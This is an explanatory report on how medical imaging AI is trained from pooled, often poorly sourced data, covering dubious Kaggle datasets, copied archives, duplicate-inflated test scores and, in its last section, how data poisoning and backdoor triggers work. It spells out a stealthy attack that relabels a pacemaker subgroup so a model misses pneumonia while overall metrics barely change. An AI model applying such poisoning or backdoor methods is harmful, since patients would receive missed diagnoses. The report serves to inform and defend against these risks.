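# Poisoning and evasion risks in medical imaging AI trained on data from unverified sources

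## How medical imaging AI comes to rely on many sources of data

Medical imaging AI is software that analyses X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms or photographs of the retina to help clinicians, for example by scoring how likely a disease is or outlining a suspected tumour. Most current systems learn to do this from examples that their developers gather from hospitals, image archives and public websites. An attacker can poison the training data by adding or altering examples so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. In an evasion attack, someone changes an image before the finished model analyses it, so that the model gives a wrong answer. Similar problems arise without an attacker when people mislabel images by accident or scans come out noisy or blurred.

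Many AI products for medical imaging are commercially available. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised for the American market. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries on it up to June 2026, including 1,230 (76.2%) in radiology. The agency added 335 entries in 2025, compared with 18 in 2016. Each entry is an authorisation, so successive versions of one product count separately, and Alshahrani puts the number of distinct devices at 1,195. The list does not show how many hospitals use them. About a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging machines with built-in AI, which clinicians may not recognise as AI.

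### One chest X-ray, from scanner to model

When a doctor orders a chest X-ray for a patient with a cough, a radiographer confirms the patient's identity, positions her, takes the X-ray and checks that the lungs are in frame and the image is sharp enough to read. The machine saves the result as a DICOM file. DICOM is the standard file format and network protocol for medical images, and each file contains the pixels and a header with fields for the patient's name and number, the date, the machine's manufacturer, the body part, the view and many other details.

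The machine or the booking system fills in some header fields automatically. Staff fill in others, and these can be wrong or empty. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* covers 808,585 images from OMI-DB, a British mammography database. An implant or another medical device showed in 7,134 of the images, but the breast implant field read "true" on only 2,916 of those, or 40.9%. Some of the remaining entries may be correct, because devices such as pacemakers are not breast implants, but the paper describes the use of the field as inconsistent.

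The machine then sends the file to the PACS, the archive where the hospital stores its images. A radiologist opens the file and dictates a report. Software matches the file to the doctor's order, and the radiologist would notice a knee scan filed as a chest scan. These checks are meant to help treat one patient. A radiologist does not ordinarily check whether the image has changed since it left the scanner, and has no reason to consider whether it would make a good training example.

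Perhaps years later, a developer asks the hospital for chest X-rays. A committee approves the request, and a data analyst or research coordinator searches the archive and exports the matching files. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) lists both jobs, along with radiology technicians, among those that give people legitimate access to the systems where training data originates. To remove the patient's identity from the exported copy, software deletes the name, replaces the patient number with a code, shifts or deletes the dates, and blanks out any text the machine printed into the image. Staff usually check a sample for names the software missed.

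Removing patients' identities from images protects their privacy but makes the images harder to check later. If the hospital destroys or withholds the key that links codes to people, a developer who doubts an image cannot find out what happened to the patient. Abtahi and colleagues argue more broadly that privacy law in the United States and the European Union, though essential, can hamper the audits across institutions that would reveal manipulation.

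The image also needs a label, in this case "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Radiologists can label every image themselves, which is slow and expensive, or software can extract the label from the existing report. The software has to distinguish "pneumonia" from "no sign of pneumonia" and decide how to label "pneumonia cannot be excluded". Even if it reads the report perfectly, the label reflects only what one radiologist wrote for a colleague who could see the patient. *Navigating the unseen peril* (2024), a review of data risks in medical imaging, calls manual annotation the gold standard but reports significant variability between physicians. It gives the example of two neurosurgical datasets, RESECT and BITE, in which a later review found inconsistencies. The usual safeguard is to have several people read the same images and settle disagreements by vote or by asking a senior reader. When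 labels come from reports, careful developers compare a sample of them with a human reading.

Next, the developer's engineers pool the file with images from elsewhere. They convert all the images to the same size and brightness scale and map each hospital's terms onto a common list, which means deciding whether "consolidation" and "infiltrate" count as pneumonia. They drop files that will not open, and careful engineers also remove duplicates. Then they divide the images into three parts. They train the model on the largest part, use the second (the validation set) to choose between versions, and hold back the last for a final test. All images of one patient should stay in the same part, or the test will include people whose X-rays the model was trained on.

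Regulators use "validation" more broadly, to mean all the evidence that a device works. Most of that evidence is agreement between the device's output and the labels. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* examined every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved up to 5 December 2025 and found that three had been tested on patient outcomes. Once a hospital installs the product, new X-rays pass from the PACS to the model, a score appears beside the image, and a radiologist decides how to interpret it.

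### What a classifier learns, and how developers score it

A classifier is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in an image's pixels and returns a score between 0 and 1 for "pneumonia". Training computes a penalty for the gap between that score and the image's label. A common penalty is −ln(*p*) for an image labelled "pneumonia" and −ln(1 − *p*) for one labelled healthy, where *p* is the score. Training then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this process many times over the whole training set.

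If the model gives an image of a diseased lung a score of 0.9 for disease, the penalty is about 0.1 when the label is correct. If someone has labelled the image healthy, the penalty is 2.3, and training pushes the weights away from a correct answer. A false label therefore does more damage than a missing one. Training also never gives the model a definition of pneumonia. Learning any pixel pattern that correlates with the label will lower the penalty, even if the pattern has nothing to do with the lungs.

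A small example shows how developers measure the result. Nine patients have X-rays, four with pneumonia and five without.

| | Scores from the model |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Healthy | 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 |

If the hospital treats every score above 0.5 as an alarm, the model catches three of the four sick patients. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it finds, is 75%. The patient with a score of 0.3 is a false negative, a sick patient the model classifies as healthy. One healthy patient, with a score of 0.7, triggers a false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would catch all four sick patients but raise the number of false alarms to two.

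The AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here there are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, and the diseased patient has the higher score in 17 of them, which gives an AUC of 0.85. Both measures are averages over the test set. If a model misses every case in a group that makes up 1% of the diseased patients, overall sensitivity falls by at most one percentage point, which few people would notice. Both measures also rely on the test labels being correct. When the test images come from the same pool as the training images, a model that repeats labeling errors common to the pool can be scored as correct.

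### Why developers pool, and how

The most obvious reason to combine data from many sources is that a single hospital sees too few cases of a rare condition. Suppose a condition shows on one chest X-ray in 10,000 and a hospital takes 50,000 a year. That hospital would need 200 years to collect 1,000 examples, but 200 such hospitals together would need only one. Images of children are also scarce, because doctors try to limit children's exposure to radiation. In *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that only 42 of 952 AI devices carried labelling specifically for patients under 18. They cite NeoCLIP, a research programme whose collection of more than 20,000 chest X-rays of newborns spans 16 years.

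The other reason to use many sources is variety. Scanners render the same chest differently and hospitals treat different patients, so a model trained on data from one site may do badly at another. Existing collections do not supply this variety by themselves. According to *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty*, nearly all public population-scale imaging datasets come from high-income settings, and a 2023 review of 110 MRI datasets found none from low- and middle-income countries. *Mammography datasets and artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection* reports that published mammography research relies on a few North American and European collections, chiefly DDSM, MIAS and INbreast. Developers who want representative data therefore have to look for more sources, and the data from each new source should be checked.

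Developers have the most control over images they get through a direct contract, under which a named hospital supplies agreed files and answers questions about them. Public collections are cheaper but vary far more in quality. *Navigating the unseen peril* describes a range from neglected sites with dead and insecure pages to archives where a submission takes months, and adds that many repositories accept images from anyone. Public data is also used to test commercial products. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* counted 192 datasets behind the validation studies of eye-imaging AI on sale in Europe, Australia and the United States, of which 87 (45%) were publicly available. The share for training data could be higher or lower.

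Users also download public collections, convert the images to JPEG or PNG and upload them again, perhaps mixed with other images and under a new name. The conversion removes the DICOM header, which records the scanner and its settings. Datasets of unknown origin often arise this way.

A developer can also rely on other people's data without handling their images, by starting from a pretrained model. Someone else has already trained this model, usually on a large collection of images, and the developer continues its training on a smaller set of their own. The developer receives the model's weights but not the original images, so they can't inspect those images for problems that carry over into the model. Abtahi and colleagues construct a scenario in which one corrupted pretrained medical model reaches 50 to 200 institutions. They present it as threat modelling and report no such incident.

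Federated learning turns the arrangement around: hospitals keep their data and send only model updates to a coordinator. In the basic version, the coordinator sends every hospital the same starting model. Each hospital trains it for a while on its own images and returns the new weights. The coordinator averages them, counting each hospital in proportion to its number of images, and sends the average out for another round. With three hospitals holding 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 images, the new model is

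*w* = 0.5 *w*₁ + 0.3 *w*₂ + 0.2 *w*₃,

where *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are the weights that the hospitals return. Patients' images never leave the building, which is the attraction. For the same reason the coordinator cannot look at a single image or label, and normally has to accept each hospital's word for how many it has. A dishonest participant can exploit this.

### How much outsiders can learn about the sources

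Developers publish little about where their training data came from. In 2024 *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 imaging products. All 14 specified the software's inputs and outputs, but only five gave the locations of the training data, three described how people had annotated it, and two named the imaging equipment. More recently, the trade publisher OPEN MINDS reported in *Half of 24 FDA cleared clinical AI or machine learning devices* on 24 FDA-cleared devices for dementia, not all of them necessarily imaging products. For 12 of these devices, researchers found no information on training or validation data in FDA summaries or journal articles. Both samples are small, and neither gives a rate for the 1,230 radiology entries on the FDA list.

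If a device's public FDA summary omits the source of its training data, the regulator may still know it. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used a language model to extract facts from 1,227 of these summaries, which average 11 pages, while a full submission often runs to hundreds. They also found that mentions of testing at more than one site had risen from 20% of summaries to over 50%. This is progress in testing, or at least in reporting it, but it doesn't show where the training images came from. The American College of Radiology runs a directory of imaging AI and, as it explains in *Unlocking AI Transparency in Radiology*, asks manufacturers how they developed and trained their products, though disclosure is voluntary.

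### Three questions inside the word "unverified"

When people call a dataset unverified, they may doubt that it came from the stated source, that its files are unchanged, or that its labels are correct. Checking each of these requires a different kind of evidence.

Contracts, controlled accounts and digital signatures help establish who supplied the data. Hashes are usually used to check whether a file has changed. A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, and altering a single pixel produces a different string. Anyone with an earlier hash of the file can therefore check whether it has changed since. Confirming that a diagnosis is correct, such as whether a patient had pneumonia on the day of the image, requires a second reader, a CT scan, a laboratory result or follow-up of the patient.

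An image's source, whether its file has been altered, and whether its label is correct must be checked separately. A well-known hospital can sign and send an unaltered file whose label is wrong because software misread the report, and an anonymous uploader can post a genuine X-ray with the right diagnosis. Saving an image as a JPEG means it no longer matches its original hash, though the pneumonia may be as visible as before, while a hash computed after tampering will match the altered file. Legitimate processing can also prevent verification. Removing the patient's name changes the DICOM file, so the exported copy no longer matches a hash of the whole file from the scanner, and the developer has to trust whoever handled it in between.

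The route by which data arrives decides which of these checks a developer can make at all.

| Route | Is the source who it claims to be? | Is the file unchanged? | Is the label true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | The contract names the hospital | Both sides can agree on hashes at export | The developer can ask for reports or a second reading |
| Public collection | Depends on how the host vets contributors | Only if the host publishes hashes | Depends on the documentation |
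| Re-uploaded copy | The uploader is often not the hospital | Only by comparison with the original, if anyone can find it | The copy carries over the original's errors and may add more |
| Pretrained model | The vendor is known, the hospitals often are not | A hash covers the weights, not the images behind them | Out of the developer's reach |
| Federated learning | The coordinator knows the participants | The coordinator sees updates only | Only the hospital itself can check |

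A computer can compare hashes and signatures for a million files in hours, but physicians would have to review every image to verify a million labels. For some images, the X-ray alone isn't enough to tell whether the label is correct.

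## Datasets of unknown origin and how bad data enters without an attacker

Google owns Kaggle, a website where people share datasets and compete to build the best model from them. It hosts over 550,000 datasets and has 28 million users, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. Users upload the data and write the descriptions, and Google relies on them to state where the data came from.

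Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Australia, searched Kaggle for data on clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a disease. He found many medical datasets with no information about their origin. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) examines two of them, one on stroke and one on diabetes, and traces where they had been used. Both are tables with a row for each supposed patient, and neither contains images. But Kaggle also hosts hundreds of medical image collections and relies on their uploaders in the same way.

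The team picked these two datasets because many peer-reviewed papers used them and neither had a clear origin. The study therefore can't show what share of Kaggle's medical data is equally doubtful. Adrian Barnett, a statistician at QUT and co-author of the study, plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out.

### Two tables and their supposed patients

*Inimeste ravi toetavad TI-mudelid põhinevad kohati kahtlastel andmetel*, ERR Novaator's Estonian summary of a report in *Nature*, describes the two tables most fully.

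| | Stroke table | Diabetes table |
|---|---|---|
| Supposed patients | Just over 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Uploader | A data scientist in Spain | A data engineer in India |
| Uploader's account of the source | Confidential | Withheld, citing privacy rules |
| What looked wrong | Almost no missing values | 18 distinct blood glucose values, thousands of repeats |
| Prediction models built on it | 104 | 21 |

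Real medical records have gaps, because patients miss appointments or drop out of studies and staff skip questions. The glucose readings are stranger still, with only 18 distinct values for 100,000 people, so more than 5,500 supposed patients share each value on average. A laboratory that reports glucose to the nearest milligram per decilitre would produce far more distinct values.

Someone could innocently produce a table like this by taking genuine records, deleting every incomplete row and rounding the glucose readings into bands. Rounding would also create some of the repeats, since two people are more likely to match when every column is coarse. But neither uploader reported doing this. Gibson and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify the authenticity of either table, but they stop short of claiming that someone made the patients up. They also checked both tables against nine items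 on the origin of data from TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for prediction models. Both scored 0 out of 9, according to QUT (2026).

Training data is called tainted if it is false, mislabelled, fabricated or altered, whether or not anyone meant harm. The study contains no evidence that either uploader was trying to poison a model. Barnett points to a more ordinary motive, the rankings and badges that Kaggle gives people for uploading popular datasets, which they can put on a CV.

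### From an upload to a heart clinic

Gibson and colleagues found 125 studies that built prediction models from the two tables, and 86 review articles that cited those models. There was evidence that three models had been used in clinical practice, and a medical device patent cited one. The Medical Republic reports that the studies came from 32 countries and that 11 further models were built into computer or phone tools with a user interface. Two of these tools, both stroke risk calculators, were still open to the public when the study came out.

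Some of these numbers differ from those in the preprint, which the team posted in February 2026 and most of the news coverage describes. The preprint counted 124 papers. ERR Novaator's figures of 104 stroke models and 21 diabetes models add up to 125, which would fit the preprint's count if one paper used both tables. Coverage of the preprint also mentioned at least two models in hospitals, while the final version lists three with evidence of clinical use.

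Most of the evidence of clinical use comes from the papers themselves. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* describes three such papers. One stated that a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another claimed that its model had diagnosed a stroke, and the third said that its model was being deployed in a local heart clinic. Other accounts differ on the locations. Exame's *Modelos de IA para doenças podem ter sido treinados com dados incertos* (2026) mentions hospitals in Indonesia and Spain. ERR Novaator mentions the same two countries and describes a heart clinic in the United States that tried a model on a small group of patients. It adds that the researchers knew of no diabetes model in clinical use.

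Exame notes that nobody has confirmed a wrong diagnosis. This is only mildly reassuring, because ERR Novaator reports that it is unclear how many clinics use the models or what harm they have done. Retraction Watch links the patent to the California Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California, but a patent doesn't show that anyone makes or sells the invention.

Authors, reviewers and editors let 125 papers through, partly because some of the papers named an origin for the data that the table itself lacked. According to Retraction Watch, two papers attributed the stroke data to clinics in Bangladesh, one to organisations including the WHO, one to clinical volunteers and one to electronic health records from McKinsey & Company, the consulting firm. These accounts can't all be true of the same file, but a reader who saw only one of the papers would have had little reason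 to doubt it.

The data's popularity also helped keep it in use. When Gibson and Barnett raised their concerns on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research, one author replied with a list of 25 other articles that had used the same data. *Scientific Reports* retracted his paper in April. In early July a new preprint defended its use of the stroke table on the grounds that over 100 research articles had used it. That figure came from Barnett's own work on why nobody should use the table, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*.

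Journals had retracted seven of the papers by 10 July 2026, according to QUT. The stroke table was still online after that, and new papers that use it keep appearing. *A multi-modal data fusion and real-time monitoring on stroke risk prediction*, a 2026 paper on federated learning, links to the table's Kaggle page and describes the columns as patients' characteristics.

Researchers elsewhere also commonly rely on a few convenient files. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a 2026 review, covers 169 studies of AI for kidney disease, 60 of which used the same public table of 400 cases or a direct copy of it. The review does not suggest that this table is fake, but any mistake in it would affect more than a third of the studies.

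### Photographs of strokes that were not strokes

In December 2025, *Scientific Reports* published a paper on a model meant to detect strokes from a person's face in real time. The model was trained on two Kaggle collections of photographs that supposedly showed people who had had a stroke. Although these were photographs rather than scans, they entered the training set the same way a re-uploaded X-ray would.

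The creator of one collection, stored in a folder called "droopy", described it as educational and claimed that it held 1,024 images of "different patients". Barnett found two images of Sylvester Stallone in it, one as Rambo and one on the red carpet. George Clooney, Angelina Jolie and Daniel Craig each appeared more than once, often in the same picture. The collection also included images of children and infants. A reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online, showed that many of the photographs were of people with Bell's palsy.

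The Bell's palsy images are probably a worse problem than the celebrity images, though the celebrities got the attention. Bell's palsy is a weakness of one side of the face that comes from the facial nerve and usually passes, while a stroke is an emergency in the brain. Both can make a face droop, so doctors need to tell them apart. A model that learns from photographs of Bell's palsy labelled "stroke" is trained to confuse them. The false diagnoses are also harder to spot, because finding them takes a clinician or the patient's records, while a careful layperson could have spotted Rambo.

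Barnett told Kaggle that the collection was scientific nonsense, but Kaggle left it up. He then matched four of the photographs, several apparently of a girl under 18, to a paper published years earlier in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association*. The journal made a copyright complaint, and by July Kaggle had removed the collection. Its page now shows an error message with no explanation. Retraction Watch asked how people who use a dataset learn that it has been removed, but the company did not address the question. The removal did not affect copies people had already downloaded, and at least two other papers published in 2026 used the photographs.

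*Scientific Reports* retracted the December paper on 29 June. In its notice, the journal said that it could no longer verify the data through the original source and that there was no information on whether anyone had confirmed the diagnoses. It later retracted two more papers that relied on other public datasets, including the stroke table. The journal's publisher, Springer Nature, had dealt with problems involving photographs of faces before. According to Retraction Watch, it had already acted on nearly 40 publications whose models used children's faces without consent or verification.

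In a case that came to light in November 2026, none of the labels are plausible. More than a dozen papers since 2023 have claimed that AI can predict a person's blood type from a fingerprint with high accuracy. Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026) reports that the papers used several Kaggle collections whose images all seem to come from the Sokoto Coventry Fingerprint Dataset, which contains no information on blood type. If researchers in Australia are right about this, somebody added the blood types later without any way of knowing them. The high accuracy would then need another explanation, such as copies of the same fingerprint in the training and test sets.

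### Children's lungs in the COVID-19 collections

In early 2020 researchers wanted to train models to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays and CT scans, but no hospital had years of cases. People gathered images from whatever sources they could find, and others merged these collections, which sometimes overlapped. The literature grew quickly. *Creating strong predictive models in oncology* mentions a search of PubMed, the index of medical papers, that returned over 1,000 articles on detecting the infection from chest X-rays with deep learning.

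Roberts, Driggs and colleagues reviewed this work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. IEEE Spectrum reports that only 62 of 415 papers passed two standard checklists for quality and reproducibility, and that the reviewers considered none of the 62 fit for medical use, although two of those models were already in clinics.

Sixteen of the 62 papers used a collection of children's chest X-rays as their healthy examples and did not mention this in their methods. The COVID-19 images were of adults. A child's chest is smaller, with different proportions and bones that are still growing, so a model could separate the two groups without looking at the lungs. It would also do well in testing if the test images had the same mix of healthy children and sick adults. In a hospital where all the patients are adults, it could not use these differences to detect COVID-19.

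The children's X-rays may all have been genuine and correctly labeled "healthy". The problem arose when someone combined them with X-rays of adults, and the lack of an age column hid it. A table of patients' ages by diagnosis would have revealed the problem, but checking files and labels one by one would not.

An international team led by Laure Wynants reached a similar verdict on a broader set of tools. Of 232 algorithms for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course, the team found none fit for clinical use and two promising enough for further testing, MIT Technology Review (2021) reported. Not all of these algorithms used images. Biostatistician Ben Van Calster, who has also studied COVID-19 prediction models, found the worst data quality problems in those based on images, according to Retraction Watch. These reviews cover work done in a hurry at the start of a pandemic, so their failure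 rates should not be applied to imaging products in 2026. But merging collections is still routine, and the mistake with the children was not specific to COVID-19.

### Six hundred and forty versions of one archive

*Copycats*, by Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024), is the most systematic study of copied medical images. They took the ten most cited datasets in each of three fields (medical imaging, ordinary photographs and text) from Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to their data. For each dataset, they recorded where the original was stored, what licence it had and where else it was available. They also used software to collect the documentation for the versions on Kaggle and on Hugging Face, a similar platform.

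The main example is the ISIC archive of skin images, which researchers use to train models to recognise melanoma. The original challenge datasets take up 38 gigabytes. In May 2024 Kaggle had 640 datasets explicitly related to ISIC, totalling 2.35 terabytes, about 62 times as much. Hugging Face had another 27. Some of these versions add something useful, such as outlines of the lesions. But several of the most popular, with around 13,000 downloads, gave no original source or no licence.

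The same thing has happened to other collections. The team found 350 Kaggle datasets related to BraTS, a collection of brain tumour scans, and 24 related to INbreast, the mammography collection. One person had uploaded INbreast again as a backup. A dataset titled "ACDC lung" contained images of hearts, apparently because ACDC is the abbreviation for two unrelated collections, one of heart MRI scans and one of microscope images of lung tissue.

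People who re-upload a medical dataset often keep only the images and disease labels needed to train a model, and drop the patients' age and sex, the scanner, and the codes that show which images belong to the same person. Even among the ten original medical datasets, only six clearly identified the patient for each image. Without details of the patients and scanners, nobody can test whether a model works worse for women, or whether it has learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease.

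Corrections to a dataset rarely reach copies hosted elsewhere. The maintainers of LIDC-IDRI, a collection of lung CT scans, post notices of errors and updated labels in red type on its website. Someone who downloads a three-year-old copy from another site will not see these notices and may train on labels the maintainers have withdrawn.

The platforms' quality signals are not much help. Kaggle gives each dataset a usability score and uses it to rank search results. A dataset can score 100% even if its update schedule is "never" and its origin is described as vaguely as "uses internet sources". The score seems to depend more on whether the uploader fills in the form than on what they write.

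*Copycats* acknowledges most of its limits. It covers a small number of famous datasets, and the researchers did not contact Kaggle or Hugging Face. They also trained no models on the copies, so the study shows how far the copies have spread but not how much they worsen diagnoses.

### How duplicates inflate a test score

The effect of duplicates on a test is easy to calculate in a made-up example. Suppose a model classifies 70% of new patients correctly, and always gives the expected answer for an image it has already seen in training. A developer merges several collections without noticing that 30% of the images have a copy elsewhere in the pool, then puts a random 80% of the images into the training set. For a test image that has a copy, the chance that the copy went into training is about 80%. So the model has already seen 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of the test images, and its measured accuracy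 is

0.24 × 100% + 0.76 × 70% = 77.2%.

If every test image has a copy in the training data, the model scores 94% on the test, but it is no better, and a hospital that installs it will still get 70%. False labels make this worse because a copied image usually keeps its label, so the test counts the model's repeated error as correct.

Different images of one patient can have a similar effect, since a model may recognise the person's anatomy. If each patient has four images and the developer randomly assigns 80% of all images to training, a test image has a 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, chance of sharing a patient with at least one training image. Keeping each patient's images together would prevent this, but it requires patient codes, which are missing from many copies.

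Comparing hashes would catch only exact duplicates, so it would miss the copies *Copycats* found that people had cropped or otherwise processed. Software that compares how similar two pictures look can find more of these, but it also produces some false matches.

Developers usually guard against such errors by testing on a second collection, but this can also fail if that collection contains copies of the training data. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found ten versions of PAD-UFES-20, another collection of skin images, on Kaggle, and one of them contained data from ISIC. A developer who trained a model on ISIC and tested it on that version would wrongly believe the test was independent. Successive editions of ISIC's own challenges also overlapped, and some cases appeared in both training and test sets.

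Two copies of one image can also have opposite labels, for instance when one collection has corrected a diagnosis and another has not. The training loss for the pair is −ln(*p*) − ln(1 − *p*), which is smallest when the model's score *p* is 0.5. Training on both copies therefore pushes the model towards giving the two labels equal probability on that image, even though one of them is right.

### Were the data only for testing methods?

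Several developers have defended their use of the Kaggle tables. M. Karpagam, a computer engineer in India whose model was among those in the study, said that developers often use public data to test the framework of an algorithm. She said her team had not intended to draw clinical conclusions and did not know the data was artificial when they published. A Kaggle spokesperson told Retraction Watch that synthetic data on the site is legitimate and meant for benchmarking and development, and that it should not serve as primary evidence for medical decisions.

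For some papers this is a good defence. *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*, from 2026, uses a stroke table from Kaggle to illustrate how many patients a study needs. The arithmetic works whether or not the patients existed. But the paper calls the table a retrospective cohort, which means a group of real people studied through their past records, and a later reader could take that as confirmation that the patients were real. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, also from 2026, handles the issue better by stating that its 1,000 records could not be confirmed as coming from real patients and are treated as a benchmark for methods.

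The defence is weaker when a paper compares methods to find the best one for patients. If somebody invented the data, the winning method is the one that best recovers the pattern they put in, which may have little to do with how strokes occur.

Most of the papers also went well beyond testing methods. The Medical Republic reports that 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations, which is about 87 papers if the counts of 104 and 21 still apply. The team that wrote that it was deploying its model in a heart clinic can't also claim that the model was only a benchmark. Karpagam may well be describing her own team's intentions accurately, but a doctor who finds a published stroke model with a working calculator can't know what its developers intended.

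A better argument that commercial products are safer is that companies can obtain images under contracts that cover quality and documentation. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues therefore consider it unlikely that commercial systems in clinics rely solely on open datasets. None of the cases above shows a manufacturer training an authorised imaging device on fabricated images. But some commercial imaging AI does use public data, as the validation studies of eye-imaging products showed, and most manufacturers publish too little for an outsider to check what they trained on. A contract with a hospital also offers no protection when a model's developers install it in a clinic themselves.

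## Data poisoning and how it works on medical images

Data poisoning requires intent, and nobody has shown that the people behind the stroke table or the merged COVID-19 collections wanted a model to go wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a vocabulary for attacks on AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), describes data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training set by inserting or modifying examples. It does not cover failures that arise without an adversary, such as ordinary inaccuracy. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), similarly defines poisoning as the deliberate injection of malicious samples to manipulate a model.

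### Changing the data to change the model

An attacker who poisons data never has to touch the model. The developer trains it, and the attacker only influences what the developer trains it on. Call the altered training set *D*′. As usual, the developer searches for the weights that give the lowest total penalty on it:

*w*\*(*D*′) = the *w* that minimises *L*(*w*, *D*′).

The attacker cares about a different quantity, *A*, which measures how far the finished model is from doing what they want. It could be the share of tumours in some group of patients that the model still finds. Out of all the changes they are able to make, they look for the *D*′ that makes

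*A*(*w*\*(*D*′))

as small as possible. Researchers call this bilevel, or two-level, optimisation, because one minimisation sits inside another. The developer solves the inner problem without knowing that there is an outer one.

Solving the outer problem exactly is rarely practical, because testing each candidate *D*′ would require training another model. Attackers can instead compute the changes on a substitute model and hope that they carry over to the real one. Many attacks involve no calculation and follow a simple rule, such as "label these images healthy". They still count as poisoning, because the attacker chose the rule for its effect on the model.

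What an attacker can change depends on their access. Someone who can edit X-rays in an archive may have no control over the diagnoses that radiologists give them. NIST calls this restriction a label limit, and it distinguishes clean-label poisoning from ordinary poisoning, in which the attacker also controls the labels.

### Carelessness, fraud and sabotage

Tainted data counts as poisoned only if someone corrupted it deliberately. A tired annotator might mislabel forty X-rays of small collapsed lungs as normal, and an attacker who wanted a model to miss small collapsed lungs might relabel the same forty images. The two training sets would be identical, and so would the models trained on them. Inspecting the files therefore can't show whether the mislabeling was deliberate. That requires evidence about people, such as who had access and what they stood to gain.

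Distinguishing an annotator's mistakes from deliberate poisoning is still useful in practice. Unlike an annotator making mistakes, an attacker might adapt to avoid a new check. Training annotators better would reduce their mistakes but wouldn't stop an attacker.

Billing fraud is harder to classify. A hospital that records pneumonia in patients who don't have it, because the insurer pays more for them, deliberately falsifies data for gain. But it profits from the records themselves, *D*′, and not from any model trained on them, *w*\*(*D*′). A developer who later trains on these diagnoses is using data tainted by fraud rather than by poisoning.

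It does count as poisoning if the hospital knows that its records will train a model that flags patients for higher payments, and inflates the diagnoses so that the model will flag more of them. The false records could be identical in both cases. A hospital that knows about the model but doesn't care what it learns would still fall outside the definition. That seems lenient, but otherwise any known error in a shared dataset would count as an attack.

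Researchers can also deliberately poison their own models for harmless purposes. In *Improving explainable AI with patch perturbation-based evaluation pipeline*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2023) planted triggers in a COVID-19 X-ray classifier to test software that highlights the parts of an image behind a model's answer. Because they knew where each trigger was, they could check whether the software highlighted it. Medical researchers seldom test such software well. Of 55 applications to COVID-19 imaging that the team reviewed, only eight included an evaluation by human experts.

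### Flipped labels, general damage and chosen victims

The simplest attack changes only labels. Suppose a training set contains 500 X-rays with pneumonia, and an attacker relabels 50 of them, picked at random, as healthy. If nothing in the images sets the 50 apart, the model does best by giving all 500 the same score *p*, the one that minimises

−0.9 ln(*p*) − 0.1 ln(1 − *p*).

The minimum is at *p* = 0.9, so the model is slightly less confident than before but still raises the alarm at a threshold of 0.5. To prevent the alarm, the attacker would have to relabel more than half of the 500. Real networks don't follow this example exactly, partly because they are large enough to memorise individual images. But it helps explain why NIST warns that an attacker may have to flip the labels on a large percentage of the data to make a model unusable.

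NIST calls wrecking the model an availability attack because it leaves users without a working system. The earliest known poisoning attack, from 2006, was an availability attack on software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Developers can usually notice such attacks because accuracy, AUC and the other standard measures all fall. A medical imaging product poisoned this way would probably fail its tests and never reach a patient, provided that the test labels are correct.

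An attacker can do much more damage by concentrating the false labels. Suppose 25 of the 500 pneumonia patients have a pacemaker, which shows clearly on an X-ray, and the attacker relabels 20 of them as healthy, changing 4% of the pneumonia labels. The best score for pneumonia with a pacemaker drops to 0.2, so the model can learn to miss pneumonia in these patients. Even if it misses every one, its overall sensitivity falls by no more than five percentage points, which a developer could attribute to a difficult test set.

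This is a targeted attack on a subgroup. Other targeted attacks aim at a few images that the attacker selects in advance. That is difficult for the attacker in medicine, where the scan that matters may not have been taken yet. NIST describes targeted attacks in general as notoriously hard to defend against, and cites an impossibility result for attacks on subgroups.

Poisoning can also harm patients by exposing private information, even if it causes no wrong diagnoses. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) states that poisoning can make a model much more vulnerable to membership inference, in which an outsider works out whether a particular record was in the training set. If the training set came from a study of a rare disease, knowing that a patient's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

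### How a backdoor gets into a model

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger to some training images and usually changes their labels to the answer the attacker wants. The trigger can be a small square in one corner, and anyone who later puts the same square on a new image gets that answer from the trained model. Researchers first demonstrated this in 2017 with an attack called BadNets, which used ordinary photographs. NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the images the model sees in use. After poisoning the training set, someone therefore still has to get the trigger onto a patient's scan.

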